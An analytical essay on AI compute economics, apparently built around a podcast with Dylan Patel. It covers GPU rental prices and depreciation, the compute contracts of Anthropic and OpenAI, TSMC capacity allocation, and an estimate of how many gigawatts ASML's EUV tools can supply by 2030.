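If an H100's running costs are $0.35, it makes sense to keep renting it out at $0.70, even if the owner will never recover the purchase price. So even if data centres were full of ten-year-old GPUs, Burry could still be right that their owners had overstated their early profits.

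For chips bought in 2023, rental prices so far are evidence against him. An owner who rented out an H100 on a one-year contract in March 2023 and renewed it every March at the midpoint of SemiAnalysis' range would have charged $3.05, $2.80, $1.95 and then $2.35. The first three years' rent would have exceeded the full five-year cost in Patel's model by about 11%, and the fourth year's would be nearly all profit. Owners who paid the inflated server prices of the 2023 shortage did less well. But 2023 buyers benefited from high rents at the start, which someone who bought an H100 in early 2025 did not get.

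Renewals are good evidence too. SemiAnalysis found customers renewing H100 contracts at the same rates they had agreed to two or three years before. Some of the renewed contracts run into 2028, so those customers evidently expect to use the chips until they are about five years old.

The best test will be the rent that chips earn in their fifth and sixth years, when newer generations are on sale in volume. At the end of 2026 the oldest H100s were only about four years old, and Rubin had barely begun to ship. The A100, which Nvidia introduced in 2020, is already old enough. The host imagined companies turning A100s back on in 2030 if AI really took off, which would make five years too short a lifetime. If A100 and H100 rents hold up while new chips are sold out but collapse when they aren't, Burry will have been right about normal years, even though he was wrong about these.

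Prices for different contract lengths give some idea of what the market expects. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding It Up*, collected contracts from company disclosures in October. The neocloud CoreWeave was getting about $40 million per megawatt a year on deals of three to six months, while IREN, another neocloud, was getting a little over $20 million on three-year deals. Five-year contracts paid $9.7 to 18.7 million. If a three-year price of $20 million is the average of the expected yearly rents, and the first year is worth $40 million, the other two must average $10 million, 75% less than the first.

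That overstates the expected fall, because owners accept a lower price in return for certainty, which also helps them borrow. The contracts may also date from different stages of the shortage. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in April that long contracts were not always cheaper than on-demand rental, because some companies were paying extra to be sure of getting chips. The finding came from Silicon Data, a startup that publishes a curve of expected GPU rents. Still, few owners would sign for five years at less than half the short-term price if they were confident that price would last.

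### Do dearer chips favour better models?

The host suggested another consequence of scarce chips, based on the Alchian-Allen effect in economics. Adding the same fixed cost to a good product and a mediocre one makes the good one relatively cheaper, so people buy more of it. In his example, a good apple costs $2 and a mediocre one $1. A $1 tariff on each raises the prices to $3 and $2, so the good apple goes from costing twice as much as the mediocre one to 1.5 times as much.

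Patel asked whether both prices go up by a dollar or by 50%. The effect depends on which, because a 50% increase would make the apples cost $3 and $1.50, and the good one would still cost twice as much.

He then applied the idea to Opus and Sonnet, a larger and a smaller model from Anthropic. Suppose an hour on an H100 produces one million tokens of Opus or two million of Sonnet, and the rent goes from $2 to $3. He concluded that the price difference between the models shrinks. But the cost of a million tokens changes as follows:

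| H100 rent | Opus | Sonnet | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | $2.00 | $1.00 | 2 to 1 | $1.00 |
| $3 | $3.00 | $1.50 | 2 to 1 | $1.50 |

Opus still costs twice as much as Sonnet, but the difference in dollars has grown. The extra dollar is a fixed cost per hour of computing, but customers buy tokens, and each Opus token takes twice as much computing. More expensive chips therefore act like a 50% price increase rather than like the tariff on apples.

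In general, let the better product cost *P* and the cheaper one *p*, and let their prices go up by *T* and *t*. The better one becomes relatively cheaper only if

*T*/*t* < *P*/*p*.

For the apples, *T*/*t* is 1 and *P*/*p* is 2, so the effect occurs. For the tokens both ratios are 2, and nothing changes.

An added cost would favour Opus in the same way only if it were equal for each token or task, whichever model does the work. Examples are a tax of $1 per million tokens or the cost of an employee's time to check the result. If a job takes a million tokens and the check costs $10, the total is $12 with Opus and $11 with Sonnet, and most people would pay the extra 9% for the better model.

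The host's original suggestion was slightly different and more convincing. He thought customers might accept a higher profit margin for a slightly better model because they were already paying so much for the computing. This works when two competing models need the same amount of computing. Suppose computing costs $2 per million tokens for each model, and the lab with the better model adds a $2 margin while its rival adds $1. The prices are then $4 and $3. If the computing cost rises to $3, the same margins give prices of $5 and $4, and the better model's premium drops from 33% to 25%.

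Patel observed that most usage and revenue were already going to the best models. That fits the host's suggestion, but it would also happen if the best models could do jobs that the others could not, whatever the price of an H100.

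## Who reserved the chips, and at what price

A lab that signed a five-year contract for H100s in 2024 still pays the old price, while a lab that sought them in March 2026 paid as much as 20% more. Patel thinks this gives the labs that committed early much higher profit margins. Early commitment also determines which labs get chips at all, because cloud providers sell most new capacity before they switch it on.

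### What a late buyer pays

A lab that needs computing at short notice can try to outbid other buyers for chips whose contracts have expired, since some contracts from 2023 to 2025 ran for only six months to three years. It can also turn to clouds, some of which have unsold capacity or capacity they had meant for their own projects. Or it can let a cloud company run its models for customers and share the revenue, as Anthropic does with Amazon through Bedrock, Google through Vertex and Microsoft through Foundry.

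Revenue sharing costs more as the model becomes more profitable. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), Anthropic pays for the computing behind these services and also reportedly gives the cloud provider about half of the gross margin. If a megawatt costs $12 million a year and earns $18 million, the provider takes half of the $6 million margin, or $3 million. If it earns $50 million, the provider takes $19 million. The operating margin of Amazon's cloud business rose 2.1 percentage points in a single quarter, which Eliahou Ontiveros, Brookhart and colleagues (2026), writing for SemiAnalysis, attribute mainly to spending on Anthropic's Claude models through Bedrock.

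Anthropic also rented from SpaceX, which had built data centres for its own AI models. Verdict reports that Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for more than 300 megawatts at one site in Memphis and more capacity at another. Patel said in August that SpaceX was charging $25 million to $40 million per megawatt a year, while most computing cost $10 million to $15 million. The table compares these prices, assuming a megawatt brings in $50 million, one of the figures Patel gave for Anthropic.

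| How the lab gets the megawatt | Lab pays per year | Lab keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary long contract | $12 million | $38 million |
| SpaceX, low end | $25 million | $25 million |
| Revenue shared with a cloud | $31 million | $19 million |
| SpaceX, high end | $40 million | $10 million |

Even the most expensive option leaves a profit, so a lab in this position would rather overpay than go without. At SpaceX's price, the lab also gets flexibility, since either company can end the contract with 90 days' notice. The lab commits to only $6 to 10 million per megawatt for those 90 days, compared with $60 million over a five-year contract at $12 million per megawatt a year.

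The advantage of old contracts also shrinks as a lab grows. Suppose OpenAI rents its first two gigawatts at $10 billion each and adds four more at $13 billion. It pays $72 billion a year, 8% less than a rival that rents all six at the new price. If it grows to 12 gigawatts at the new price, the saving falls to 4%. Patel likewise said in March that most of the cost is in the capacity a lab adds each year. To keep its advantage, a lab has to keep reserving chips before they are made.

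### OpenAI's deals and Anthropic's caution

OpenAI signed contracts for far more than its revenue could cover. Besides the largest clouds, it signed with Oracle, CoreWeave, the newer NScale and even SoftBank Energy, which had never built a data centre. In the second half of 2025, investors doubted that OpenAI could pay. Shares in Oracle and CoreWeave fell, and Patel says suppliers refused to sign new deals with OpenAI for about four months. Then OpenAI raised $110 billion, enough to rent eight to 11 gigawatts for a year, and suppliers began signing again.

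Anthropic deliberately signed for less compute than it thought it could use. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had explained on the host's podcast that he didn't want to go bankrupt if revenue took off at a different time than he expected. The host found this hard to reconcile with Amodei's forecast of "a data center of geniuses" within two to five years, which the host thinks should earn trillions of dollars.

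The two views are compatible, because the rent is due on a fixed date and the revenue may not arrive by then. A lab that expects to earn $100 billion next year might sign five-year contracts for $60 billion of computing a year. If it earns $40 billion instead, it is $20 billion short in the first year and still owes $240 billion for the other four. The $100 billion may well come a year later, but the lab needs a lender until then.

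The worry was reasonable given Anthropic's size in 2025. Its revenue that year was $4.5 billion, so one more gigawatt at $10 billion a year would have cost more than twice that. It was already spending $1.60 on computing and infrastructure for every dollar of revenue, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026), which analyses Anthropic's October 2026 IPO prospectus. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic has to honour its computing contracts while its customers can leave whenever they like.

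In hindsight Anthropic bought too little computing, and it admits in the prospectus that it has underestimated its needs in the past. Labs order computing 12 to 18 months before they get it, so they can't correct such a mistake quickly at ordinary prices. At $25 to 40 million per megawatt, the SpaceX contract rents Anthropic 375 to 600 megawatts for $15 billion a year. The same capacity would have cost $4.5 to 7.2 billion on ordinary terms, so Anthropic pays a premium of roughly $8 to 10 billion a year. It could afford that by late 2026, whereas signing for too much in 2025 might have ruined it.

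Patel was harsher about Anthropic's caution, but his own forecasts weaken the criticism. He said that OpenAI would have far more compute than Anthropic by the end of 2026, then predicted a few minutes later that OpenAI would be only slightly ahead. Under the second forecast, OpenAI's advantage would be mainly lower prices and better suppliers.

Anthropic has since become much less cautious. Global Data Center Hub reports that by June 2026 Anthropic had committed to purchases of at least $265.6 billion or so, up from $54.6 billion at the end of 2025. Over the same months, its leases that had not yet started grew from $50.2 billion to $321.4 billion. Published totals differ because these measures overlap. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives $542 to 567 billion, while *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives roughly $800 billion. In September,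 *Anthropic's $517B vs OpenAI's $750B Compute Race* (Parekh, 2026) put OpenAI's total almost 50% higher than Anthropic's.

### How much computing Anthropic needed

Patel estimated in March how much Anthropic would have to add by the end of the year:

1. Anthropic had recently been adding $4 to 6 billion of annualised revenue a month. At $6 billion a month for ten months, it would add $60 billion.
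2. At the gross margin that the press had last reported, serving those customers would take about $40 billion of computing a year.
3. A gigawatt rents for about $10 billion a year, so Anthropic would need four more gigawatts.

Anthropic had two to two and a half gigawatts at the time. Even assuming that it adds nothing for research and training, the estimate comes to a total of six gigawatts or slightly more. Patel thought that Anthropic would reach five or six with difficulty, including the capacity that Amazon, Google and Microsoft use to serve its models.

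The margin in the second step is one third, because $20 billion of the $60 billion is left after paying for computing. The result depends heavily on it:

| Gross margin | Computing for $60 billion of revenue | Gigawatts at $10 billion | Gigawatts at $13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | $40 billion | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| 50% | $30 billion | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| 70% | $18 billion | 1.8 | 1.4 |

Within months, the bottom row was closer to the truth. In an interview that Wallstreetcn published in Chinese around June, Patel put Anthropic's gross margin above 70%. The prospectus also suggests this. By Forlini's account, Anthropic had second-quarter revenue of $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on computing. Subtracting those figures from the half-year totals gives $4.7 billion and $3.3 billion for the first quarter. Each extra dollar of revenue therefore came with about 33 cents of extra computing spending,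 including any for research, whereas Patel had assumed 67 cents for serving customers alone.

Revenue grew faster than his straight line, which rises from $20 billion a year in early March to about $53 billion in mid-August. Mowshowitz reports third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, an annual rate of $67 billion. He considers this a slowdown because revenue grew 45% that quarter, after more than doubling the quarter before.

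The capacity forecast has held up better than the reasoning behind it. *Anthropic’s Mega Data Center Sprint ahead of its Mega-AI IPO* (Parekh, 2026) gives 1.4 gigawatts for Anthropic in 2025, five in 2026, 9.5 in 2027 and over 15 in 2028. Serving customers seems to take much less computing per dollar of revenue than Patel assumed, but the labs have been moving capacity towards research and training, whose share he had held constant. Five gigawatts by the end of 2026 was still an ambitious target. At ordinary rents, the second-quarter bill corresponds to about two gigawatts, so Anthropic had to more than double its capacity in six months.

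Much of the capacity Anthropic signed for during 2026 arrives later. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes Anthropic's large April expansions with Amazon and Google. Amazon aimed to deliver one gigawatt of this capacity in 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to buy up to 2 gigawatts of GPU capacity from AMD* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in July to buy up to two gigawatts of GPUs from AMD, Nvidia's main GPU rival. Those are due to start running in 2027.

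OpenAI's spending is consistent with Patel's forecast of six gigawatts or a little more. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026. At $10 billion to $13 billion per gigawatt, that pays for an average of four to five gigawatts over the year. A company that starts the year with two gigawatts and ends with six or seven needs about that much.

How far behind Anthropic was at the start is less clear. The figure of 1.4 gigawatts for Anthropic at the end of 2025 comes from a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts. Yet Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing that year, 42% of OpenAI's $16.3 billion. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less because it uses many of Amazon's and Google's own chips. If the second explanation is right, cheaper chips made up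 for some of the cost of committing late.

### How Nvidia got most of N3

Chip designers similarly compete for TSMC's wafers, one level up the supply chain. The host cited a SemiAnalysis forecast that Nvidia would have around 70% or more of TSMC's N3 capacity by 2027, and wondered why TSMC would let one customer dominate. Nvidia itself spreads its GPUs among many small cloud providers so that no buyer gains too much power over it.

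Patel answered that Nvidia had ordered earlier and on firmer terms than Google or Amazon. It signed orders it could not cancel or return, and may have paid deposits. TSMC also checks whether a customer can get the other parts it needs. When it asked the memory makers and circuit-board suppliers such as China's Victory Giant, it learned that Nvidia had secured enough. Google and Amazon were less convinced about demand in 2025, and chip delays of a few months weakened their case.

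N3 capacity was opening up because Apple, which had used most of it in 2025, was moving to the next process, N2. By the end of 2026, most of Nvidia's CPUs (general-purpose processors), switches and networking chips will use N3 along with its GPUs.

This seems at odds with TSMC's usual preference for serving steady businesses first. Patel says TSMC is keener to make Amazon's Graviton CPUs than its Trainium AI chips on the same process, and keener to make AMD's CPUs than its GPUs. TSMC expects CPU demand to grow slowly and reliably, and it doesn't want empty factories after an AI boom. An order that Nvidia can't cancel removes much of that risk, which probably explains why TSMC made room for it.

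SemiAnalysis expects AI to use 86% of N3 in 2027. If Nvidia does take 70%, Google, Amazon, AMD and everyone else would share about 16% for their AI chips. This figure is rough because Nvidia's 70% may include CPUs and networking chips that aren't included in the 86%.

### The TPUs that Google sold

Google sold about a million of its seventh-generation TPUs to Anthropic, although its own lab could have used them. Patel said people at Google DeepMind thought the sale was insane, while Google's executives and its cloud business disagreed.

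According to Patel, the two main people on Anthropic's compute team came from Google, and they realised before Google did how valuable TPUs were about to become. Early in the third quarter of 2025, Google's planned TPU output rose several times within six weeks, largely to supply Anthropic. The increase was so sudden that Google had to explain it to TSMC. Then the image model Nano Banana and Gemini 3 brought Google a rush of users, and it asked for more wafers. By then, he says, TSMC was sold out and could offer perhaps 5 to 10% more for 2026, with anything beyond that having to wait until 2027.

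Patel calls this "the narrative I've spun myself" from data on wafer orders and on data centres that Anthropic arranged with the developer Fluidstack. Such data can show when orders jumped and roughly how large they were, but not what Google's executives knew or why they agreed to sell. He also cites Gemini's revenue, which was close to nothing for most of 2025 and reached an annual rate of $5 billion in the fourth quarter. That jump makes it plausible that Google didn't foresee its own needs.

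Google's later behaviour makes the sale look less like a blunder. In April 2026, when it knew how scarce chips were, it agreed to a much larger expansion with Anthropic, which expects to spend another $125 to 150 billion on TPU computing between 2028 and 2031. Google also owns part of Anthropic, so it profits from Anthropic's growth. On the other hand, the host said in August that Google was renting computing from SpaceX at $40 billion a gigawatt. That is three times the usual price, which shows that Google is short of chips.

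### Apple's place in the queue

Apple has most of TSMC's N2 capacity in 2026, but it is growing more slowly than the other customers. Patel expects its share to be closer to half in 2027 and then to drop sharply, as it did on N3. He counts A16, a variant whose first customer will be an AI company, as part of N2. Apple used to be the first to adopt each new process, but AMD is already moving to N2 at about the same time as Apple.

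The host asked whether AI companies could pay TSMC to drop Apple as a customer. Patel doubts it, partly because it takes more than a year to design a chip for a new process. He expects AI companies to prepay for more factories and TSMC to give Apple slightly less than it orders. Later, TSMC may require Apple, too, to book two years ahead and prepay. Apple will probably order less anyway, because memory and other parts have become more expensive and it can't pass all of the increase on to consumers.

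### Who can raise prices

A supplier can raise its price if it has something scarce that it hasn't already sold on a long contract. More than 98% of CoreWeave's computing capacity is under contract, for over three years on average, so it can charge today's prices only for the capacity it adds.

SpaceX and Meta are in a better position because they built data centres without first finding a customer. They can use the computing themselves or sell it to a lab that is desperate for it. Patel said SpaceX would recover its investment in a year. Excluding running costs, a $50 billion build would take 15 months to pay back at $40 billion a year in rent, or two years at $25 billion a year.

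Few others can copy them. A typical cloud company can't borrow the money to build until a customer signs a contract, so it has to agree on a price before it builds. For this reason Patel expects most computing to rent for less than $20 billion a gigawatt even at the end of 2027.

Further up the chain, memory makers have raised prices quickly. TSMC has chosen to raise them slowly, though it meets both conditions and could charge much more. Nvidia already earns high margins, and its $90 billion of long-term supply contracts make it hard for rivals to get around it. Patel thinks that if labs keep paying SpaceX's prices, Nvidia and then the memory makers will ask for a share.

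The labs have gained the most since 2025, when they were selling at a loss while chip companies made large profits. In March Patel predicted their margins would rise a lot during the year, because they were so short of capacity that they had to drive some demand away. Anthropic's computing bill did fall from 160% of revenue in 2025 to 55% in the first half of 2026, although more efficient models could also explain the fall. Patel believes users still capture most of the value. He mentions the trading firm Jane Street and Meta, which uses Anthropic's models to improve its advertising systems, but gives no figures.

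### Two labs with most of the world's compute

If labs can earn several times more from a megawatt than other buyers, they can outbid them for it. In August Patel concluded from this that OpenAI and Anthropic would control most of the world's usable computing towards the end of 2028. He said they were getting about a third of the capacity coming online in 2026. On the path he and the host discussed, by 2028 they would take 70 to 80% of new capacity and have about 50 gigawatts each.

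The 100 gigawatts are hard to reach even on Patel's numbers. His upper bound for new capacity in 2028 is 80 gigawatts. If the labs got 80% of that, they would add 64 gigawatts that year and would need to have the other 36 by the end of 2027. Parekh's figure for Anthropic is 9.5, and OpenAI forecasts a "low double-digit" number, which Epoch AI illustrates with 12, for a total of about 21.5. For 2028, the reported figure for Anthropic is a little over 15 gigawatts, less than a third of 50. The labs may well raise their plans again, as Anthropic did throughout 2026, but they would need very large increases to reach 100 gigawatts.

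The claim that the two labs will have most of the world's computing is less demanding than the 100-gigawatt claim. Epoch AI's estimates make it plausible, though its date is somewhat early. Epoch estimated that the labs had 15 to 20% of the computing in operation at the end of 2025. In its illustration, the labs start with 20% and pass half in 2029 by quadrupling their computing every year while the world's total triples. Starting from 15%, they would pass half about a year later.

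Patel gave several reasons why the labs might not get so much of the supply. They would have to pay $25 million to $50 million a megawatt, and Google, Meta and Amazon might refuse to sell. At $25 million, 100 gigawatts would cost $2.5 trillion a year. Patel also counts the computing that Amazon uses for Anthropic's models on Bedrock as Anthropic's. This makes little difference so far, because such services made up only about 10% of Anthropic's computing in 2025.

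His greatest doubt was about regulation and safety. In August the labs were holding back their best models, including OpenAI's Astra, and without those models they might not earn enough per megawatt to outbid everyone else. This problem had eased by October, when Mowshowitz named Astra among the reasons Anthropic had lost ground to OpenAI.

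## How many gigawatts the EUV machines allow

The labs can only buy as many chips as the factories can make, however much they bid. Patel puts the ceiling at 200 gigawatts a year by 2030. He estimates how many wafer exposures the world's EUV machines can make in a year, then divides by the number a gigawatt of chips needs.

### How an EUV tool prints a layer

To make each layer of a chip, the factory coats the wafer with photoresist, a chemical that changes where light hits it. A lithography tool projects the pattern onto this coating through a stencil called a mask. Other machines then develop the coating and etch or deposit material where the pattern has left the wafer bare. An N3 wafer goes through about 70 rounds of lithography. Older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) tools do around 50 of these, and EUV tools do the 20 with the finest patterns.

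The best DUV tools use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, so it can draw much finer lines, but it is hard to produce. An EUV machine shoots about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second through a vacuum chamber. A laser pulse flattens each droplet, and a much stronger pulse turns it into a plasma so hot that it gives off EUV light. Patel describes three pulses, but by the standard account, the tools in today's factories use two.

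Glass and air both absorb EUV light, so the machine keeps the light in a vacuum and uses curved mirrors instead of lenses. One mirror collects the light from the plasma. Several more shape the beam and direct it onto the mask, which reflects it. Another six project the mask's pattern onto the wafer at a quarter of its size.

Patel got two details of the mirrors wrong. He said, though he wasn't sure, that their coating alternates between molybdenum and ruthenium. Zeiss, the German company that makes them, alternates molybdenum with silicon and uses ruthenium only as a protective top layer. He also thought each tool had 18 mirrors, but there are about a dozen. Each mirror reflects at best 70% of the light, so a dozen leave at most about 1.4%. Eighteen would leave at most about 0.16%, and the tool would need far longer to expose a wafer.

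The EUV tool exposes one rectangle at a time, up to the size of the largest possible die. One stage moves the mask through the beam while another moves the wafer in the opposite direction, so that the image sweeps across the rectangle. The wafer stage then moves to the next rectangle. A wafer has the area of about 80 of these rectangles, and the tool exposes them all in less than a minute, which completes one EUV pass. Patel says both stages accelerate at nine times the force of gravity. But the optics shrink the image fourfold, so the mask has to move four times as fast as the wafer, and the same figure is unlikely to be right for both stages.

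Each layer also has to line up with the ones beneath it. A layer of holes, for example, must meet metal lines that the factory printed dozens of steps earlier. Engineers call this alignment "overlay", and Patel says the whole system can tolerate an error of about three nanometres. The errors of the stages, mirrors and sensors add up, so most parts have to be accurate to less than one nanometre. If one part is less accurate than it needs to be, hardly any of the chips work.

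### Why production is slow to grow

The light source comes from Cymer, an ASML subsidiary in San Diego. ASML makes the mask stage in Wilton, Connecticut (Patel said Wilmington), and the wafer stage and optics come from Europe. ASML assembles the machine near Eindhoven, tests it, takes it apart and flies it to the customer on many planes. Engineers then spend many months rebuilding and retesting it in the customer's fab.

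The optics are probably the hardest part to expand. Zeiss makes fewer than 800 EUV mirrors a year, a dozen for each of 65 tools, so it works more like a workshop than a mass producer. Patel guesses that fewer than a thousand people at Zeiss work on EUV, and that they are too specialised to replace or add to quickly. His number may be low, since Zeiss's semiconductor division employs several thousand people, though many of them work on optics for other tools. Patel says ASML depends on more than 10,000 companies, counting its suppliers' own suppliers.

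This makes a sudden doubling of output implausible, but it doesn't explain why ASML would build only a little over 100 machines in 2030. Patel explains that mainly by saying that ASML and Zeiss haven't tried to grow faster. They think going from 60 machines to 100 is already a big expansion.

ASML's recent trouble with immersion tools, the most advanced kind of DUV machine, suggests how long its suppliers need to react. In 2025 ASML had Zeiss prepare for far fewer of these tools than customers turned out to want. In Statementdog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a transcript of ASML's July earnings call, finance chief Roger Dassen explains that deliveries were therefore low in the first half of 2026 and would largely catch up in the second. The bad forecast delayed ASML by about half a year, even though it was only getting back to the 130 or so tools it had delivered in 2025. Raising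 EUV output must take longer, because the optics are harder to make and Zeiss would have to reach a level it has never reached before.

The host asked whether people from Silicon Valley should be in the Netherlands pitching ASML. Dylan Patel suggested paying ASML a billion dollars for the right to buy ten tools in two years, then reselling that right once everyone else noticed the shortage. He doubted that ASML would agree.

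He also finds ASML surprisingly generous for a monopolist. Early EUV tools cost $150 million and he expects a price of $400 million by 2028, but he says ASML has never raised the price by more than it improved the machine. In July Dassen said the shortage was giving ASML more freedom over pricing, which the company was already using. Customers order far ahead, so higher prices will take a while to show.

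### From exposures to gigawatts

The calculation of the ceiling goes as follows:

1. A gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips takes about 55,000 N3 wafers, 6,000 wafers from the older 5 nm process and 170,000 DRAM wafers.
2. The N3 wafers need 20 EUV passes each, or 1.1 million. The other wafers bring the total to about 2 million.
3. An EUV tool exposes about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time. In a year it makes 75 × 8,760 × 0.9 ≈ 591,000 passes.
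4. A gigawatt therefore occupies 2,000,000 ÷ 591,000 ≈ 3.4 tools for a year. Patel rounds this to 3.5.
5. Chipmakers already have 250 to 300 EUV tools. ASML adds 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and slightly more each year until it passes 100 around 2030. That makes about 700 tools.
6. 700 ÷ 3.5 = 200 gigawatts a year.

Patel doesn't say how he gets from 1.1 million passes to 2 million. If a 5 nm wafer needs about 14 passes, those wafers account for only 84,000 of the extra 900,000. The remaining 816,000 must come from DRAM, at slightly under five passes per wafer. So each gigawatt needs about 2.0 tools for processors and 1.4 for memory.

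The 3.5 tools cost about $1.2 billion, compared with the $50 billion that a gigawatt costs to build, and they can produce another gigawatt's worth of chips every year. Over ten years of use, lithography tools cost about $120 million per gigawatt, or a quarter of one per cent of the total. An AI company could easily afford several times the price, so money doesn't limit the number of tools.

The 200 gigawatts is also the annual rate at the end of 2030, not the total for the year, because tools that ASML delivers during the year can work for only part of it. If there were 275 tools at the end of 2025 and ASML's output rises evenly from 80 a year in 2027 to 100 in 2030, an average of about 655 tools would be in use during 2030. At 3.5 tools per gigawatt, that is enough for 187 gigawatts. Wafers then spend months in the fab and in packaging, so many of these chips would start running in 2031.

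### How much of it AI could get

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wants to add a gigawatt a week by 2030. The host asked whether there would be enough EUV tools for that, and Patel saw no problem. Fifty-two gigawatts a year would take 182 tools, about a quarter of the 700. He thinks OpenAI is already getting about a quarter of the Blackwell chips that are deployed in 2026, so it would only have to keep its share.

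Patel expects Anthropic and Google to need about 52 gigawatts a year each too, and Elon Musk has talked of launching 100 gigawatts a year into space by 2028 or 2029. Together the four plans come to 256 gigawatts a year, which is more than the EUV machines allow, even before counting Meta, Amazon and phones.

Patel himself says AI will not get every tool. Phones and PCs need EUV too, and chipmakers keep some tools for developing new processes. If AI got half of the tool time, the ceiling would be 100 gigawatts. By the same arithmetic, the 20 or 30 gigawatts he counted in March occupy 70 to 105 tools, or 25 to 38% of a fleet of 275. This estimate is rough, because many of the chips of early 2026 come from older processes with fewer EUV layers. But it implies that to reach 200 gigawatts, AI would need all the new tools and everyone else's existing ones. The fleet grows about 2.5 times by 2030,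 and AI's share would also have to grow 2.6 to four times.

The calculation also assumes that chipmakers divide the tools between processors and memory in the right ratio. They can't easily correct a mistake, because processor and memory factories need different sets of other machines. LaPedus, in *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production*, quotes an estimate by Krish Sankar of the investment bank TD Cowen, who expects ASML to deliver 88 EUV tools in 2027. TSMC wants about 45 of them and could get 38. At two tools per gigawatt, 38 tools add enough capacity for 19 gigawatts of processors a year. All 88, divided in the right ratio, would be enough for 26 gigawatts of complete systems. TSMC makes nearly all the advanced AI processors, so the ceiling depends on its share of the tools as well as on the total. If Intel or Samsung won more of this business, their tools would count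 too.

### How many wafers an hour

The most important number is the 75 wafers an hour, and Patel didn't explain where it comes from. In a forum discussion of the article by Chiam and colleagues, a reader pointed out that ASML's specifications for two recent models come to 165 and 220 wafers an hour, and estimated that this would raise the ceiling to 400 or 500 gigawatts. Scaling Patel's 200 gigawatts in proportion gives 440 and 587 gigawatts.

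ASML's rates assume a dose of 30 millijoules of light energy per square centimetre of photoresist. Factories often use a higher dose for the finest patterns, because with too few photons some lines come out ragged and some holes don't open at all. An EUV photon carries about 14 times the energy of a DUV photon, so the same dose contains a fourteenth as many photons, and random differences in how many reach neighbouring spots matter more. At a higher dose, the wafer needs a longer exposure.

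The reader wondered whether TSMC uses a dose of about 60 millijoules. Doubling the dose doubles the exposure time at a given light power, but not the time the machine spends swapping and aligning wafers. The rate therefore falls by half at most, to 83 wafers an hour for the older model and 110 for the newer one. The older model's rate is close to Patel's figure of 75. The newer model would need a dose of at least 88 millijoules to slow to 75, and considerably more if it spends much of its time on anything other than exposure.

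The reader's other suggestion, that factories expose some layers more than once, can't explain the gap because it would add passes per wafer without slowing any single pass.

Other things do lower the average. The fleet includes machines from around 2020, which are slower than either of these models. Working tools also sometimes stand idle because the next batch of wafers hasn't arrived, and they spend some time on test wafers. So 75 could be realistic for the tools in use today, but it is less likely to be right for 2030, when most of the fleet will be machines that ASML delivered after 2025.

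Patel said he was leaving out improvements in throughput, which are considerable, to keep things simple. According to the transcript from Statementdog, Dassen expects the tools that ASML delivers in 2027 to add about 45% more wafer capacity than those delivered in 2026, with only 30% more tools. The average new tool should therefore expose about 12% more wafers than the year before. ASML also sells upgrades for machines already in use, and customers have asked it to develop more. Upgrades attract chipmakers that have run out of clean-room space, because they add capacity without taking up floor space. Patel also mentioned plans to raise the power of the light source from 500 watts to 1,000, which would help most on layers that need a high dose. If these improvements made the average tool 50% faster by 2030, the ceiling would be 300 gigawatts.

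### How many passes a wafer

Newer chips may need more EUV passes, which would reduce the number of gigawatts the machines can support. Patel says lithography has risen from about 17% of the cost of an advanced processor wafer around 2014 to about 30% now. Memory manufacturers are replacing groups of DUV exposures with single EUV exposures because it is cheaper. ASML's managers said in July that the DRAM generations now entering mass production use more EUV layers than earlier ones.

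Memory has a large effect on the ceiling because a gigawatt needs three times as many DRAM wafers as N3 wafers. Raising DRAM from five passes per wafer to eight would add 510,000 passes per gigawatt and lower the ceiling from 200 gigawatts to about 160. Raising the processor wafers from 20 passes to 25 would add 275,000 and lower it to about 176. These figures assume that the number of wafers per gigawatt stays the same. But chipmakers add layers to fit more transistors or memory onto each wafer, so a gigawatt of newer chips could need fewer wafers, or do more computing with the same number.

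A new kind of EUV machine, called high-NA, could reduce the number of passes. It has a larger numerical aperture, meaning its optics take in a wider cone of light. It can print features 1.7 times smaller than today's standard low-NA machines can, so one exposure can replace two or three. ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) announced in July that Intel had begun using high-NA machines in volume production for certain layers of its 18A process.

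High-NA EUV tools won't change the total much for now. ASML expects to deliver only four or five in 2026, at about $400 million each. LaPedus notes that TSMC considers them too expensive and has no plans to use them in the near term. Without TSMC, they can't add much to AI processor production, though memory makers are also testing them.

### Why watts are an unsteady measure

The ceiling in gigawatts also depends on how much power each chip draws. If every designer went from today's one watt per square millimetre to two, for the 20% gain in performance that Patel thinks possible, a gigawatt would need half as many chips, and therefore half as many wafers and EUV passes. The ceiling would double from 200 gigawatts a year to 400, but each gigawatt would provide only 60% as much computing as before. The industry would still make the same number of chips, each 20% faster, so the computing capacity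 added each year would rise by 20%.

Conversely, if designers found a way to do the same calculations with half the power, the ceiling would fall to 100 gigawatts without any loss of computing. EUV tools limit the area of silicon that factories can print, so Patel's conversion into gigawatts holds only for Rubin and for chips that draw about as much power for their size.

One watt per square millimetre also gives a way to check the figure of 55,000 wafers per gigawatt. A wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres, so 55,000 wafers have a total area of 3.9 billion square millimetres. If all of that area became working AI processors, they would draw 3.9 gigawatts, almost four times the expected one gigawatt.

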